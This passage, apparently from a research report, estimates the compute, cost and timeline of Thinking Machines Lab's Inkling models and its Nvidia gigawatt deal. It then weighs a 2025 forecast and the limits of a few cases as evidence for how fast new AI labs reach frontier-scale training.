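**What the run cost.** A GB300 at 35 per cent utilization performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so Inkling's pretraining would have taken 3.5 million chip-hours, or 100 days on about 1,500 chips. At the 10 per cent utilization Arcee seems to have achieved, it would have taken 12 million chip-hours, or 100 days on about 5,100 chips. Renting a B200 cost just under $5 an hour in January 2026. If Thinking Machines paid about the same per GB300, pretraining cost $18 million to $62 million, or at most about 3 per cent of the seed round.

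The company could probably have paid for a larger run. If it had spent the whole $2 billion on compute and 10 to 23 per cent of that on the final run, it could have afforded 1.3 to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 11 to 26 times Inkling's pretraining compute. It also had to pay its staff and run Tinker, which left less for compute, but Inkling's size was probably still partly a choice. Axios describes the company's strategy as a bet that businesses care more about adapting a model than about having the smartest one, and a smaller model is cheaper to adapt and run.

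The same calculation supports the cost estimate for the hypothetical lab. Even the high figure falls short of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a lab with $2 billion in total could not have matched Grok 4's training compute.

**How good the model was.** Thinking Machines described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available". It scored 41 on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. That put it first among American open-weight models, three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but behind the best Chinese ones. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a leaderboard where people compare web applications built by different models. It did much worse on factual questions, with a hallucination rate of 63 per cent.

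As with the distilled models described earlier, a good score on one leaderboard is poor evidence of a frontier run.

Axios reported in July that Thinking Machines was already training more powerful successors to Inkling. The two second-generation models it has released since are smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 17 billion active parameters, released on 5 November. If the company trained it on as many tokens as Inkling, pretraining took 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as Inkling's. The company attributes the model's better results partly to more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run, and that run could make the total higher.

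Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, a score the company presents as far above those of its earlier models. Inkling scored 41 in July, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the scale since then, and the two scores aren't comparable. Inkling 2 Mini, with 3 billion active parameters, followed two weeks after Inkling 2 Small, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026). A larger model may still be in training, but none of the releases so far shows the company moving toward a frontier-sized run.

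### The gigawatt agreement

On 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting early in 2027. Nvidia also invested in the lab, and both companies called the investment significant but did not give the amount. Exame's *Nvidia estuda aporte de US$ 2,5 bilhões na Thinking Machines* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the chip supply alone was worth tens of billions of dollars.

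Inkling can't have been trained on this gigawatt, although some coverage of its release presented it as a product of this agreement. The company used GB300 systems, and the agreement's Vera Rubin systems were not due until the following year. The GB300s may have come from Google. Doolpa's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Signs Multibillion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026) reports that in April the company agreed to expand its use of Google's cloud, including GB300 systems that it had already tested. Doolpa is a minor outlet that relies on TechCrunch for the deal's value, and neither company appears to have confirmed where Inkling was trained.

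The sequence matches the advice for the hypothetical lab to rent enough compute for the first models and sign early for the large cluster. The first deployment comes 10 to 12 months after the agreement, somewhat less than the 12 to 18 months that Anthropic allows. Nvidia's shareholding may have helped.

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public report of where the gigawatt will be, who will own the hardware or whether any of it is running. The target date has not arrived, so the lack of reports doesn't mean the project is late. But volume shipments of Rubin racks had reportedly already been delayed. The "early 2027" target also covers only the start of deployment. FutureSearch's median forecast of 0.9 gigawatts for the company by the end of 2028 implies that the rest will take nearly two more years.

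The company can't pay for a gigawatt with the money it is known to have. At Jensen Huang's price per gigawatt, the seed round would cover about 4 per cent of the cost. At the prices in the IREN and Nscale contracts, renting a gigawatt would cost $11 billion to $16 billion a year.

Thinking Machines Lab has been slow to raise new money. Talks about a round at a $50 billion valuation had failed by January 2026, according to Exame. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks on at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026), citing The Information, put the total at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia. Two months later the company was still preparing a $5 billion round, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится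 привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). There seems to have been no announcement since then that the round has closed.

If the new round does close, $6 billion would rent a gigawatt for four and a half to six and a half months. But a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 140 megawatts for 100 days. At Nscale's price, the round would pay for that much capacity for more than two years.

If that much capacity is working by the end of March 2027, Thinking Machines could start a run of this size 20 months after its seed round, close to the simulation's median of 19 months. If the company does so and discloses the run's size, that would be the first direct test of the estimate by a lab founded since xAI.

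Staffing is another reason for doubt, because the simulation assumes that the people who prepare the run are still there when the cluster is ready. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta in 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Стаценко reports that a third of the team has left. The company has also hired. The Indian Express gave a headcount of roughly 200 in July, while Exame cited estimates of 140 to 169 in September.

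### A forecast from June 2025

In June 2025, a forecaster on an internet forum considered nearly the same question for 2026. He counted five companies that had the compute for frontier training and were trying to build AI with general human-level abilities: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He knew of no other contender, though he saw a very small chance that Huawei would supply enough chips to a Chinese company. He based his argument on how quickly the price of a frontier training system was rising.

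| Year | Frontier training system | Forecaster's price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 chips in GB200 racks | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips in GB200 or GB300 racks, about a gigawatt | $35–45 billion |

A company that raised the money would still need at least a year: nine months or more for the building and its power and cooling, and two to three months to install the hardware.

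The prices have held up well. At $60,000 per installed chip, 100,000 H100s cost $6 billion. Epoch AI later estimated that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion, which is within the range for 2026, although Huang's figure is higher.

A year was also right as a minimum, since the fastest sites in Epoch AI's data took just over a year. It would have been too low as a central estimate, because a typical gigawatt site takes 2.1 years. The forecaster based his 2026 system on the Abilene campus and expected all its buildings to be ready in summer 2026. Epoch AI later expected them at about the same time.

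The list of five companies is harder to score. As the forecaster expected, no lab founded since xAI is known to have joined it. However, Microsoft may now be close, judging by MAI-2's base model. Microsoft would be an exception to the count of five, but it fits the forecaster's reasoning because it already had the money and the data centers.

He was unsure whether xAI could raise the $30 billion to $35 billion it would need for a 2026 system. xAI got the money, but through a merger with SpaceX that few outsiders would have forecast. SpaceX spent about $20 billion on the AI business between January 2025 and March 2026, and Colossus 2 had reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents by August.

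He also wrote that a company without its own system would be at the mercy of the few that had one. Anthropic got chips within weeks through its contract for Colossus 1, but SpaceX can take them back. The forecast gave little weight to renting, which is probably the quickest way for a new lab to get started.

Thinking Machines is the hardest case for the forecast. The forecaster thought the compute barrier was becoming insurmountable for companies without impressive results of their own. Nine months later, Nvidia signed an agreement for a gigawatt, the size of his 2026 frontier system, with Thinking Machines, which had not yet released a model. If Nvidia delivers, the barrier was lower than he thought. Even then, Thinking Machines would only start to receive its gigawatt in 2027, while OpenAI was completing a system of that size in 2026. The largest sites are growing so fast that a gigawatt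 would no longer be a frontier system by the time Thinking Machines had all of it.

### What a handful of cases can show

Only three labs in the table have a first model whose compute outsiders can estimate, and only one of those models was frontier-sized. Three cases can reveal an estimate that is wrong by years, but they are too few to determine whether the median should be 19 months or 24.

The wider group of new labs is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because most of them could never have afforded a frontier run and the experiments before it. The 29 neolabs counted by *The Economist* raised only $0.8 billion each on average. If each had the same independent chance *p* of having carried out a frontier run, the probability that none had done so would be (1 − *p*)²⁹, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below about 10 per cent. A complete absence of frontier runs would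 therefore suggest that fewer than one such lab in ten gets there, but it would not show how long a lab with $5 billion a year would take.

Outsiders also hear little about failures. A lab that loses a month to a faulty network, or abandons a run halfway, has no reason to announce it. Builders publicize record times such as 122 days, but projects that take three years get attention only if a satellite company or a newspaper looks for them. An estimate based on well-known cases is therefore likely to be too early.

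The founders were unusual too. Elon Musk could put his own companies' money and staff behind xAI. Murati had been chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD invested in her seed round. A lab with the same budget and unknown founders would probably wait longer for chips and have more trouble hiring people who had trained large models. The lower figures for research preparation in the hypothetical lab's schedule already depend on it having some of this experience.

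Another bias works in the opposite direction, because labs that never aimed for the largest run look slow when their compute is compared with the leaders'. Thinking Machines built Inkling for customers to adapt, and Arcee had far less money. Their models show what a new team can finish in a given time, which is a lower limit on what it could have done if a frontier run had been its only goal. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, nevertheless counts Thinking Machines among the companies trying to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so its aims may change once it has the chips.

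The choice of starting date matters as much as any of these biases. Thinking Machines took 17 months to release Inkling counting from its founding, 12 months from its seed round, and less than nine by its own account. The estimate for the hypothetical lab starts on the day it receives $5 billion for its first year. The new labs all received their money in stages, often only after they had hired a team or signed a deal for chips, so some of the work that the hypothetical lab does after funding happened before funding at the real labs.
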